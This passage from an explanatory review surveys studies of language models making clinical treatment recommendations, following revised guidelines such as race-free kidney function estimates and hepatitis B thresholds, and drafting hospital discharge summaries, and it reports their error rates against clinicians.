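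The models' errors therefore came mainly from misreading the reports rather than from gaps in their knowledge of the guideline. Google's PaLM 2, for example, had the guideline in its prompt but still recommended a catheter valve for a healthy 56-year-old man because of "severe frailty" and previous heart surgery, both of which it had made up.

Roeschl and colleagues suggest that the models favoured catheter valves because the internet contains more text about them than about surgery, but they did not test this. The catheter valve is the newer treatment, so the bias does not seem to come from older practice. In *Authors' Response to Peer Reviews* (2025), Roeschl and colleagues confirm that they used all nine models without fine-tuning.

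Too much text had also caused problems in a 2024 study, in which Hager and colleagues tested models on MIMIC patients who had come to the emergency department with abdominal pain. According to Roeschl and colleagues, withholding relevant information from the models made their diagnoses more accurate.

Other studies found better agreement. *AI-Automated Risk Operative Stratification for Severe Aortic Stenosis* reports that a commercial model matched the heart team in 90% of 231 cases, though this is a raw agreement rate and isn't comparable with kappa. Software first extracted the relevant data from the records, and the model then reasoned with the guideline. This fits the Berlin result that models do better with prepared information.

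The direction of a bias can also differ between models from the same company. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Treatment Decision-Making* compared two versions of ChatGPT, o1 and 4o, with a heart team's decisions on 128 patients with blocked heart arteries. o1 was better at identifying the patients the team had sent for bypass surgery, while 4o was relatively better at identifying those chosen to have their arteries widened through a catheter.

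### Liver cancer in 13,614 Korean patients

In *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma treatment recommendations*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared models with a much larger set of past decisions, using registry data on 13,614 Korean patients diagnosed with liver cancer between 2008 and 2020. ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 received the data together with American and European guidelines from the time of each diagnosis, and had to name the single best treatment. None of the models was fine-tuned on the patients' records.

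ChatGPT's recommendation matched the treatment the patient had received in 31.1% of cases, Gemini's in 32.7% and Claude's in 26.8%. Yang and colleagues did not score the recommendations against the guidelines, so these low rates don't show that the models departed from them.

ChatGPT may have followed the guidelines too rigidly. It matched the doctors for 2,079 patients with intermediate-stage cancer, and it also had exactly 2,079 matches on conventional chemoembolization, in which doctors inject a cancer drug into the tumor's blood supply and then block that supply. If these are the same patients, every match at this stage was on the standard treatment. The researchers had attached the patients' data as a spreadsheet and asked the models to fill in a treatment column, so ChatGPT may have applied a few rules to thousands of rows instead of assessing each case individually.

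In some of the mismatches, both treatments were probably acceptable. For 839 patients with early-stage cancer, ChatGPT recommended surgery but the doctors had used radiofrequency ablation, which destroys the tumor with heat. Guidelines list both as potentially curative. The registry also lacked details that can rule out surgery, such as the tumor's exact position and the patient's wishes.

By contrast, *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors* reports "substantial concordance" between models and the specialists at a single center. That study compared the models' output with the specialists' recommendations, whereas the Korean registry records the treatment patients received. A patient who refused surgery that the model and the specialists had both recommended would count as a mismatch only in the Korean study.

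Yang and colleagues also examined survival. Among early-stage patients, those whose treatment matched ChatGPT's recommendation had a death rate about 26% lower than the others, after adjustment for other factors. Among advanced-stage patients, those whose treatment matched had a death rate 65% higher than the others.

Yang and colleagues attribute this pattern to differences between the patients, not to the quality of the models' advice. The results therefore don't show that doctors should follow the model in early disease and ignore it later. In early disease, the patients without a match were older and had weaker livers, which is probably why their doctors had avoided surgery. In advanced disease, the patients with a match were sicker, and the cancer had spread beyond the liver in 62.4% of them, compared with 23.7% of the others. The pattern still remained after Yang and colleagues adjusted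 for such differences in several ways. The paper also gives two figures for the share of patients with early-stage cancer, 43.2% in the text and 29.9% in a table, so the results by stage need some caution.

### Are guidelines the right standard?

Kaul and Khurshid object to treating guidelines as the correct answer. Committees of experts take years to write them, so they can be out of date. They also leave out unusual patients because they have to be simple enough for people to follow. Following a guideline also doesn't necessarily make the patient better.

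One of Kaul and Khurshid's examples is an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen legs. OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering service that cites guidelines, recommended more furosemide, a drug that removes fluid. Her doctor realized that another of her drugs, diltiazem, was causing the swelling. The doctor stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide, and the patient improved. This is a single case, chosen to make a point, but it shows how a plan based on guidelines can be worse than the doctor's.

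Kaul and Khurshid don't trust doctors' opinions as a standard either. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, two clinicians and the model GPT-4.1 judged whether each of 5,105 answers was factually accurate. GPT-4.1 agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other. But Kaul and Khurshid calculate that the same pattern of agreement could arise whether GPT-4.1 was right 100% or only 66.2% of the time.

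Doctors may also apply a different standard when they grade answers than when they treat patients. Kaul and Khurshid report that in a later version of the test for medical professionals, about 86% of the clinicians' grading criteria on clinical facts or decisions came directly from a guideline or similar document. By comparison, 55% to 60% of real care follows guidelines, though the two figures measure different things. A panel of doctors might therefore reject a plan that many of them would have chosen for their own patients.

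These are good reasons not to treat a guideline as the truth, but patients' outcomes are hard to use instead. The Korean study had survival data on more than 13,000 people and still couldn't show whether the treatment or the condition of the patient's liver explained the differences in survival. Randomized trials solve this problem, and Kaul and Khurshid want developers to use more data from them, but trials can't cover every decision in a treatment plan.

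It also matters less that guidelines are slow to change when the aim is to detect outdated practice. If a guideline dropped a treatment in 2017 and a model still recommends it in 2026, the treatment was probably outdated even before 2017, because the committee took time to act. Slow guidelines are a much bigger problem when a model loses points for recommending something newer than the guideline.

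Differences between countries are easier to deal with, because an evaluator can use the guideline for the patient's own country and date. Yang and colleagues matched the date but gave the models American and European guidelines for Korean patients, though they did tell the models when two newer treatments had become available in Korea. To allow for justified departures from a guideline, an evaluator could check plans only against strong recommendations and have clinicians review each plan that departs from them.

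### What happens when the training answers change

If past decisions are a poor standard for testing a model, they may also be poor answers to train it on. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, measured the effect of replacing faulty answers in a related public test, MedCalc-Bench, in which a model reads a patient description and calculates a medical score, such as the risk of a stroke.

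To produce the test's original answers, GPT-4 extracted the facts from each description and a script calculated the score. Ye and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate the answers with web search and a code tool, and generally kept a new answer only if at least four of five runs agreed. Physicians then worked out the answers to 50 cases chosen from those where the old and new answers differed most. The new answers matched the physicians' answers in 74% of these cases, and the old ones in 20%.

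The researchers then trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding one for matching the old answers and the other for matching the new ones. Both copies started at 28% accuracy on the 50 disputed cases. The copy trained on the old answers reached 38.4%, and the copy trained on the new ones reached 51.9%. The gap was smaller, at 62.6% against 71.4%, on a larger set of 887 cases, most of which were graded against the new answers.

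The experiment shows that a model can learn something from faulty training answers, but that the errors can limit how much it improves. This is only an analogy for clinical records, because neither set of training answers came from doctors' past decisions. The old errors were misread facts and faulty scripts, not outdated care. A medical score also has a formula, so a physician can usually work out the right answer, whereas two good doctors may choose different treatments for the same patient.

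### The test that is still missing

Researchers could test directly for inherited outdated practice by training a model on notes written before certain guidelines were published, then scoring its plans against those guidelines. None of the teams described here did this.

A developer could train one copy of a model on notes written before a guideline change and another on notes written after it, then test both on the same new patients. If the copy trained on the older notes recommended the abandoned treatment more often, the notes would be the likely cause. This test would require records from before and after the change and a model that chooses the treatment itself. Hou and colleagues had fourteen years of dated letters, but the doctor tells their model which treatment to write about. The diabetes model does choose the treatment, but its training records cover only two months.

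## Tests built on guidelines that have changed

Testing a finished model on a guideline change is much easier than training one copy on older notes and another on newer ones. A researcher finds a recommendation that changed, invents a patient who would get different care under the old and new versions, and asks the model what to do. This distinguishes outdated answers, which match the old version, from other mistakes, which match neither. An ordinary accuracy score would count both as wrong.

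Such a test would need patients for whom the two versions of the guideline recommend different care, which excludes most patients. The objections to using guidelines as a standard matter less here, because the test is meant to show which version the model follows, not which treatment is best.

### Race in kidney function estimates

One guideline revision removed a practice that was both outdated and racially biased. Doctors use the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, to judge how well the kidneys filter blood. A formula calculates it from the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. The standard 2009 formula also multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, which made their kidneys appear to work about 16% better than those of White patients of the same age and sex with the same creatinine level.

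The adjustment could delay Black patients' referrals to specialists and their transplants, according to *Critical Appraisal for Racial and Ethnic Equity in Clinical Prediction Models Extension*. In 2021, a task force of two American kidney organizations recommended a new formula without race. For a 55-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.5 mg/dL, the two formulas give these estimates:

| Formula | If he is Black | If he is White |
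|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 21.5 | 18.5 |
| 2021 | 19.8 | 19.8 |

In the United States, patients can generally start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimated kidney function falls to 20. Under the 2009 formula, this man could do so if he was White but not if he was Black. *A Health System Framework for Addressing Structural Racism* reports that Mass General Brigham reclassified one in three of its Black patients when it dropped race from its calculation.

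A researcher could test a model by giving it the man's details and asking for the estimate. If he is Black, an answer near 21.5 suggests that the model used the old formula, and an answer near 19.8 suggests that it used the new one. Running the case again with a White patient would show whether race changes the answer.

Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) ran a simpler test in *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*. Between May and August 2023, they asked four chatbots (ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude) nine questions, five times each, and physicians checked the answers for debunked claims about race.

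All four models gave race-based answers about kidney function at least once. ChatGPT and GPT-4 sometimes included race even when asked only "How do I calculate eGFR?", justifying this in some answers with a false claim about Black people's muscle mass. Doctors once made a similar adjustment for lung capacity, but race-based answers about it appeared only when the question mentioned race.

All four models rejected the myth that White people have larger brains. Omiye and colleagues suggest that human feedback in later training may have corrected the models on sensitive questions where the misinformation is well known. Raters would be more likely to miss an error in a technical formula.

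The study used five runs per question, enough to show that these errors occurred but too few to estimate reliably how often. Adam Rodman, a Boston physician, also questioned its realism, saying in an Associated Press report carried by Sentinel Colorado (2023) that "no one in their right mind" in medicine would ask a chatbot to calculate kidney function. But a model drafting a treatment plan may have to judge a patient's kidney function without anyone asking it to.

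*A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* later put the same nine questions to two of Google's medical models, Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2. Med-PaLM 2 gave appropriate answers about lung capacity and brain size, but the reviewers still found some of the problems from the 2023 study.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, measured the size of the racial adjustment. They gave three models the age, sex, creatinine level and race of 20,000 invented patients and asked for each patient's eGFR. Then they fitted a formula of the same form as the official one to each model's answers. The fitted multiplier for Black patients was 1.153 for GPT-4, 1.227 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.008 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

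GPT-4 therefore came very close to the abandoned 1.159, Claude exceeded it, and Gemini made almost no adjustment. GPT-4's estimates averaged 112 and Claude's 109, but the 2009 formula gives 97 for the same patients and the 2021 formula gives 93, so neither model was simply applying the 2009 formula. Stating the patient's race may also have suggested to the models that it mattered. All three models date from 2023 or 2024, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

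### Hepatitis B, five days after a revision

The World Health Organization (WHO) published a new guideline on chronic hepatitis B on March 29, 2024, replacing its 2015 version. Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 on April 3 and 4, 2024, for *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations*. The model could hardly have trained on the new guideline by then.

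The test uses five cases on which the 2015 and 2024 versions of the guideline differ. In one, a 36-year-old man has 3,000 units of viral DNA per milliliter of blood and a raised liver enzyme. The threshold for treating such patients was 20,000 units in the 2015 version and 2,000 in the 2024 version, so only the newer version recommends treating him. If he had 50,000 units, both versions would recommend treatment, and the case would not show which one a model follows.

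GPT-4 answered each of the five cases twice, first without the 2024 guideline and then with its full text attached. Seven physicians judged whether each answer agreed with the guideline. Agreement rose from 51% of ratings (18 of 35) to 91% (32 of 35). But five cases is a small sample, and GPT-4 gave the second answer in the same chat as the first, so the first may have influenced the second.

Siepmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 mostly followed the 2015 version when it answered from memory. Yet in about half the ratings, raters judged those answers consistent with a guideline published only days earlier. One explanation is that a model can learn the new advice from other sources. European liver specialists, for example, had recommended treatment above 2,000 units since at least 2017.

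Some cases were also poor tests of which version GPT-4 was following. For a man with osteoporosis and poor kidney function, both versions recommend the drug entecavir and differ only on the alternative, so an answer of "entecavir" would fit either one.

### When the old answer is the correct one

Guan and colleagues built a much larger test, TempoMed-Bench, from guidelines in a free archive of medical papers. They used language models to compare successive versions of each guideline, pick out recommendations that had changed, and write 721 multiple-choice questions about them. Each question gives the guideline's year and five options: the new recommendation, the old one, two wrong answers and "I do not know".

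Guan and colleagues asked questions whose correct answers changed when a guideline was updated. They asked each question twice, once with the year of the new guideline and once with the year of the old one. One question describes a Korean woman with diabetes, a large waist and a body mass index of 24.2. Under the Korean obesity society's 2022 guideline she is not obese, because her body mass index is below 25. Under the 2024 guideline, which also includes waist size and organ problems, she is obese.

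When the question included the new guideline's name, GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the outdated one 15.1% and the two wrong answers a combined 2.9%. Outdated advice was therefore its most common substantive error, chosen about ten times as often as the average wrong answer. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, chose the outdated recommendation 25.3% of the time.

Models did much worse when the question named the old guideline, whereas they should have done better if they were stuck in the past. Depending on the model, accuracy on superseded recommendations was 25% to 54% of accuracy on current ones. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 79.7% on current recommendations to 37.7% on superseded ones. (The 79.7% seems to leave out invalid and "I do not know" answers, which would explain why it is higher than 70.7%.) A model with this weakness might well give the 2024 answer when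 asked about the 2022 obesity guideline.

The design of the questions may exaggerate the drop. In a published example about safety checklists for radiotherapy, the current answer is the longest and includes the most safeguards. Someone who knew neither version of the guideline might choose it because it sounds like good practice. If many questions are like this, the flaw would raise scores on new recommendations and lower them on old ones.

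Guan and colleagues also tested whether models switched from old recommendations to new ones in the correct year. For every year from 2000 to 2026, they stated both recommendations and asked whether the model agreed with each. The test appears to have used 55 pairs of guidelines, judging by the published percentages. For two pairs, GPT-5 switched in the correct year; for seven, it favored the new recommendation in every year; and for 43, its answers had no clear pattern.

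Some of this apparent confusion may come from the scoring, which requires a model to agree with the old recommendation in every year before the revision. The oldest guideline behind the 721 questions dates from 2001, so a question about 2000 seems to have no correct answer. A model would lose credit for rejecting the old recommendation in years before anyone had issued it.

### Models that had the new text

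A model given the new guideline may still update a recommendation incorrectly. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ChronoEvo, a set of 1,709 revisions drawn from the guidelines that Guan and colleagues had collected. In the main test, the model received the old recommendation and the relevant evidence from the new guideline, and had to write an updated recommendation.

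GPT-5 scored each answer on three questions: did it reflect the change, was it clinically correct, and did it include every important part of the revision? A real revision shows the difference. In 2021, Spanish cancer specialists reserved "watch and wait", which means monitoring a patient instead of operating, for trials and selected patients with rectal cancer. In 2025 they recommended presenting it as an option to patients whose tumor had disappeared after earlier treatment. These invented answers would score differently:

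| Model's updated recommendation | Reflects the change | Clinically correct | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present it as an option if the tumor has clearly disappeared after earlier treatment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Present it as an option to anyone with rectal cancer | Yes | No | No |
| Reserve it for trials and selected patients | No | No | No |

All 14 models reflected the change far more often than they applied it in full. Four of them scored as follows:

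| Model | Reflects the change | Clinically correct | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| MedGemma 27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

Larger models generally did better, but even GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the 14, left out or changed something important in more than a fifth of its answers. MedGemma, which Google designed for medicine, did about as well as general-purpose open models.

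Only a minority of these failures involved keeping outdated advice. The published rate is for Qwen3-4B, a small model, which wrongly kept outdated advice in 5.9% of its 1,709 answers, or about 100. Of all its answers, 41.5% were incomplete, so at most one in seven incomplete answers contained outdated advice. The rest had other faults, such as a missing condition or the wrong group of patients.

Qwen3-4B still gave the old advice in about 11% of cases when the revision changed a recommendation's strength or extended it to more patients. The rate was 3% when the revision added a new recommendation, which usually replaces little earlier advice.

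Two surgeons reviewed 300 answers and judged 144 of them incomplete, of which 61 were also clinically incorrect. GPT-5 was more lenient, rating 57.3% of the answers complete compared with the surgeons' 52.0%. It had also helped to build the test, so it may have repeated some of its own mistakes when scoring. But scoring by a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed nearly the same gap between the share of answers that reflected a guideline change and the share that applied it in full.

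### Why the results differ

A model probably best reproduces the version of a guideline that its training text discusses most. This would explain why GPT-4 could appear to follow the old hepatitis guideline while GPT-5 usually gave new recommendations, even in response to questions about old ones. Days after a revision, nearly all the available text describes the old version. Several years later, new articles, textbooks and websites may have made the new version the more discussed one, just as newer notes would eventually outnumber older ones in the invented archive of treatments A and B.

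TempoMed-Bench provides some support for this explanation. Accuracy fell gradually for more recent guidelines and didn't drop sharply at the date when a model's training data ended. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer recommendations appear less often in training text. The kidney results also fit this explanation, since the 2009 formula had been standard for twelve years and its replacement was only two or three years old when the tested models came out. However, none of these studies counted how often each version appeared in the training data.

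ChronoEvo puts the new evidence in the prompt, so unlike TempoMed-Bench, it doesn't test whether the model remembers which version of a guideline is current. The model can still misread the text or omit a condition. A model could therefore do well on TempoMed-Bench but write incomplete updates on ChronoEvo. It could also apply a revision correctly from the text without any prior knowledge of it.

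### Supplying the guideline

The simplest remedy is to give the model the current guideline, as in the hepatitis experiment. Software can also search a guideline and add only the relevant passages to the prompt, a method called retrieval.

Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, compared five models with and without retrieval on 50 questions about a German mouth cancer guideline. With retrieval, the share of answers containing invented or false content fell from 42% to 4%, according to an automated judge that wasn't told which answers used retrieval. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.64 points on a five-point scale, though the two strongest models gained little.

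The guideline dates from 2021 and the models are much newer, so this experiment provides little evidence of how retrieval handles a recent revision. The software also searched only one document, which the researchers knew was the right one.

The benefits are less reliable when a model has to find the guideline itself. Guan and colleagues gave GPT-5 two sets of search tools. One raised its accuracy on current recommendations from 79.7% to 85.3% and on superseded ones from 37.7% to 51.9%. The other raised accuracy on superseded recommendations to 43.6% but lowered it on current ones to 76.6%. In one case, the model found the correct guideline but still answered wrongly, which Guan and colleagues attribute to conflicting information in the other documents it retrieved.

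A hospital could avoid some of these conflicts by limiting the software's searches to a library that staff keep up to date, with one version of each guideline. The model could still apply the right version incompletely, as ChronoEvo shows. When Zeng and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to prioritize the new evidence over the old recommendation, the share of answers that kept old advice fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and the share that were clinically correct rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. The share of complete answers barely changed.

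### Dating the question

Naming a year in the prompt is easy, but the TempoMed-Bench results suggest that it often has no effect on the answer. This may not matter much to a doctor who wants current advice on a guideline revised several years ago, since the models tend to give the newer version anyway. Naming the year also can't supply recommendations from a revision too recent to be in the model's training data.

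Dates matter more when a model reviews old records. Suppose a hospital asks whether its doctors followed the guidelines in 2022, and the records include the Korean woman with a body mass index of 24.2. A model that applies the 2024 guideline would count her doctor's correct decision as an error. To prevent this, the software would need to give the model the 2022 guideline as well as the date.

### Training on guideline logic

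A developer can also build guidelines into the model's training. *MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to turn recommendations from 841 guideline documents into 2,793 small computer programs. Each program takes facts about a patient and returns the recommended action. The researchers ran the programs on invented patients to produce training questions with answers, including questions about how changing one fact about the patient would change the recommendation.

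Training a version of Qwen3.5 on these questions raised its average score on four tests of medical reasoning by 5.6 points, from 53.3% to 58.9%. Retrieving guideline passages without the extra training added only 0.8 points, and training on the raw text of the guidelines lowered the score by 4.8 points. Training a model to apply rules therefore seems to help more than giving it the text. But most of these tests measure diagnosis, so they may understate how much retrieval helps with treatment recommendations.

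The researchers also gave the models passages from guidelines that they had kept out of training. The trained model chose the right action in 68.3% of 300 cases, compared with 58.7% for the original. When one changed fact called for a different action, the trained model was right in 61 of 100 cases and the original in 49. Another language model supplied the reference answers, so some of them may be wrong.

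These tests change the patient and keep the guideline the same. They don't show whether the trained model would stop applying a rule after it was revised, and training on the old version could make that rule harder to replace. The paper's main example, a diabetes rule, comes from a 2010 publication. A developer could update the relevant program, generate new questions and retrain the model, but someone would have to notice the revision first.

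The programs can also contain mistakes. One rule for collecting urine from children could recommend both an ordinary sample and a catheter, although the guideline allows a catheter only when a reliable ordinary sample is impossible.

### Where the outdated answers came from

An outdated answer in these tests can't be traced to clinical records, because general models learn from many other kinds of text too. Omiye and colleagues point out that the companies don't disclose enough about training to explain why a chatbot succeeds on one question and fails on another.

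Kidney estimates are an example of how hard it is to tell which source a model learned from. Laboratory reports used to print one value for Black patients and another for everyone else, so a model trained on hospital records could have learned the adjustment there. But the 2009 formula also appeared in textbooks and online calculators, and even articles criticizing the adjustment described it. A multiplier of 1.153 is strong evidence that GPT-4 had learned to associate race with kidney function, but it could have learned that number from any of these sources.

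ChronoEvo comes closest to testing the input route, because its prompt contains the old recommendation, much as a patient's file may contain an old treatment plan. But the prompt also contains the new evidence and an explicit request for an update. A request to summarize a patient's file usually includes neither, so the 5.9% rate can't be used to predict how often a model would carry an outdated treatment from the file into a new note.

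## Text generation in hospitals: what evaluations and live use have measured

Hospital software drafts text from real patients' files, so evaluations of it test the input route more realistically than ChronoEvo's prompts do. According to Idem Labs' *Activated, Not Audited* (2026), a white paper that argues for outside evaluation, about half of US acute care hospitals used generative AI inside the EHR by the end of 2025. Clinicians now use the summary feature from Epic, a large EHR supplier, more than 16 million times a month.

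The evidence comes from two kinds of study. In retrospective tests, researchers run a model on stored records and grade the output, which never reaches a patient. Studies of live use can show which errors remain after clinicians edit and sign the drafts, but people rarely check every sentence.

### One hundred emergency visits in San Francisco

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5-turbo on past emergency department visits at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The researchers drew 100 visits at random from 202,059 between 2012 and 2023 in which an adult went home from the emergency department. Each model turned the doctor's note on each visit into a discharge summary, with instructions to add nothing that the note didn't contain. Two emergency medicine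 residents compared each summary with the note.

| Share of summaries with | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 33% | 10% |
| A statement that contradicts the note | 10% | 36% |
| Invented content | 42% | 64% |
| Relevant information left out | 47% | 50% |

Contradictions and inventions were most common in the plan, the section that states treatment and follow-up. Omissions were most common in the physical examination.

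The reviewers' comments list 48 details that GPT-4 invented. Of these, 27 concerned what should happen next, such as a specialist appointment nobody had arranged or advice to continue current medication. Another 15 filled gaps that privacy software had left in the notes. A hospital using its own complete notes would avoid these errors. When Williams and colleagues excluded the filled gaps, invented follow-up instructions and invented warnings about when to return, the error-free share rose from 33% to 47%.

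The invented instructions were often appropriate, as if GPT-4 had taken them from a standard set for the diagnosis. This fits the argument that a model trained to predict text supplies whatever usually comes next. If so, outdated standard advice is also most likely to appear in the plan, though this is an inference. GPT-4 may have learned the instructions from patient leaflets or web pages rather than hospital records.

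An emergency physician rated the potential harm of each GPT-4 error from 0 to 7, and the average was 0.57. Only three errors scored 4 or more. In the worst, GPT-4 filled a gap with a diagnosis of vertigo "likely due to a stroke" for a patient with a migraine. Both models date from 2023, so we can infer little from the rates about current models.

### Summaries graded against doctors' own

A model's error rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often doctors make mistakes. In a second UCSF study led by Williams, *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), reviewers compared summaries written by physicians and by models for 100 hospital stays of three to six days, and rated their overall quality as similar. The models' summaries contained more errors, but the physicians' summaries were about as likely to include invented content, according to Healthcare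 Innovation's *Researchers* (2025).

The model did better in a much larger London study. *Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries* (2026), by Goldsmith, Arribas and colleagues, covers 1,294 stays at five hospitals between September 2022 and September 2023. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the summaries for 645 stays, and clinicians had written the other 649. Twelve doctors graded the summaries without knowing which ones the model had written. They would have signed 92% of the model's summaries with minor changes or none, compared with 70% of the clinicians', according to Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries*.

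The model also did better on potential harm. Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, reports the share of summaries that scored 3 or higher for harm from missing or incorrect information:

| Section | Model | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical summary | 26.2% | 45.1% |
| Plan and requested actions | 26.8% | 51.5% |

A doctor's willingness to sign a summary is also a weak test of its safety. If 92% of the model's summaries were acceptable and 26.8% had a plan with a harm score of at least 3, then at least 18.8% must have been both. Minor changes might have fixed some of those plans. The median stay was three days, so results could differ for longer and more complicated stays.

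Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, had eight clinicians grade 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch academic hospital. In each pair, a physician wrote one summary and GPT-4o, running inside the EHR, wrote the other. Total scores didn't differ between the two, but the model's summaries were more concise and less complete. Both reviewers trusted 85.3% of the model's summaries and 95.5% of the physicians'.

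### A summarizer that used 5.8% of the notes

Results were less favorable for a tool that clinicians already use. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarizes a preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues, who evaluated Epic's IP Insights across seven hospitals. The tool produced 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters and drew on an average of 5.8% of the available notes.

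The researchers built an automated detector that split each summary into single facts and flagged those that seemed invented. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 facts in 671 summaries, or about seven per summary. In a check on five other summaries, its labels differed from physicians' labels on about 3% of facts. If the detector was wrong at that rate across the 671 summaries, the true share of invented facts could be anywhere from about 9% to 15%, though five summaries are too few to be confident of that range.

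Using few notes isn't necessarily a fault, since much of the text in patients' records is copied. But the choice of notes can bias a summary, which might draw on the note that calls a patient "noncompliant" and miss the one explaining that she couldn't afford her tablets. The evaluation doesn't report how often this happens.

The tool was also inconsistent. When the researchers regenerated 385 summaries, only 37.9% had the same meaning as the original. A test that changed only the patient's identity would therefore show differences in most pairs of summaries even if identity had no effect.

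In a survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use, but only 45.9% were comfortable relying on it with little verification.

### Drafts in daily use

Stanford researchers observed a tool that drafts discharge summaries during ten weeks of live use. Eleven hospital physicians received daily drafts by email and could edit or ignore them, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*. The tool ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The physicians used its text in 57% of 384 discharges, epocrates (2026) reports, and their main concern was missing details. They rated the potential for harm as low and rarely noticed fabricated information. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that the pilot coincided with less burnout and modest time savings.

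The safety ratings came from the physicians who used the drafts, so they leave out any error that those physicians missed.

Voluntary reporting can also decline. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that a European university hospital tested with 28 physicians and then opened to all staff. Over five months, 1,028 people used it for 14,910 conversations, but there was less feedback than in the pilot. Yuksel recommends automated monitoring in addition to voluntary feedback.

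The Dutch hospital has also moved from testing to live use, where clinicians must review and edit each draft. Nadalini, Mehri and colleagues (2026) studied the pilot in *Phase 1 Implementation of LLM-generated Discharge Summaries showing high Adoption*. Adoption shows that clinicians find a tool useful, but not whether its text is accurate or fair.

The evidence on AI scribes has the same gap. *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a review in *The Lancet Digital Health* of 52 studies, only four of which were randomized trials. Clinicians were consistently satisfied with the scribes. Few researchers audited accuracy, and those who did found substantial error rates and recurring omissions. Hardly any researchers examined equity.

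A scribe depends less on old notes than a summarizer does, because its main input is the conversation. A model trained on clinicians' notes might still learn to leave out problems that patients raise, as the Veterans Affairs clinicians often did. The review describes no tests of this.

### Why a faithful summary can pass with the wrong treatment

The accounts of both UCSF studies, the London study, the seven-hospital evaluation and the Stanford pilot report no score for agreement with clinical guidelines and no comparison of summaries between patient groups. Mehri and colleagues broke their results down by department rather than by patient group. Williams and colleagues wrote that hospitals need assessments of racial and gender bias before they adopt such tools.

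*Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Goldsmith, 2026) reports a small development study by the London group in which doctors judged whether each summary showed sociodemographic bias. They saw none in 36 of 39 summaries during development and 7 of 9 in the final test. One doctor read each summary. A doctor reading this way can notice an insulting phrase, but not an average difference between groups like the one in Gemma's summaries. The guidelines the study refers to cover what a discharge summary should contain, not how to treat the patient.

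Most of the other measures concern fidelity, meaning agreement with the record. Suppose a doctor's note describes a man with high uric acid and no symptoms, calls him noncompliant with his diet and starts him on allopurinol, which the guideline doesn't support for him. A fidelity check would grade four possible sentences in the summary like this:

| Sentence in the summary | Fidelity check | Actual problem |
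|---|---|---|
| "He started allopurinol for high uric acid." | Pass | The guideline does not support the treatment |
| "He is noncompliant with his diet." | Pass | The wording blames him and gives no reason |
| "He should see a rheumatologist." | Fail | Possibly none |
| "The guideline does not support allopurinol without symptoms." | Fail | None, and the warning is useful |

The check works as intended, since a discharge summary has to report the treatment the patient received, but even a perfect score can't show that the treatment was right.

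Checks for completeness can penalize a model for leaving out details that might prejudice the next reader. A UCSF reviewer counted it as an omission when GPT-4 left out a positive cocaine test, despite calling the result "not extremely relevant". Some of these details matter for care, so leaving them all out would not solve the problem.

Links to the source notes have a similar limit. Gao and colleagues at Duke University built a search tool that links each claim to its source in the EHR. In a randomized trial with 20 participants and 200 cases, it cut the time needed by 37.6% without reducing accuracy. Such links help a clinician catch an invented drug, but not an outdated one that the source note confirms.

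### What clinicians catch when they review drafts

Hospitals rely on clinicians to correct drafts before signing them. The most direct test of this safeguard is a randomized trial in a pediatric emergency department. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes the trial from an October 2026 preprint. Researchers assigned 153 children's discharges either to the usual templates or to drafts by an open model running on the hospital's own computers. They analyzed 117 of these, 58 with AI drafts.

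Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly. The gap between these two rates is large, although the exact rates are uncertain because the errors may have clustered in a few documents.

None of the trial's 117 final records for physicians contained a discrepancy that the researchers rated seriously consequential, and families in both groups understood their instructions about equally well.

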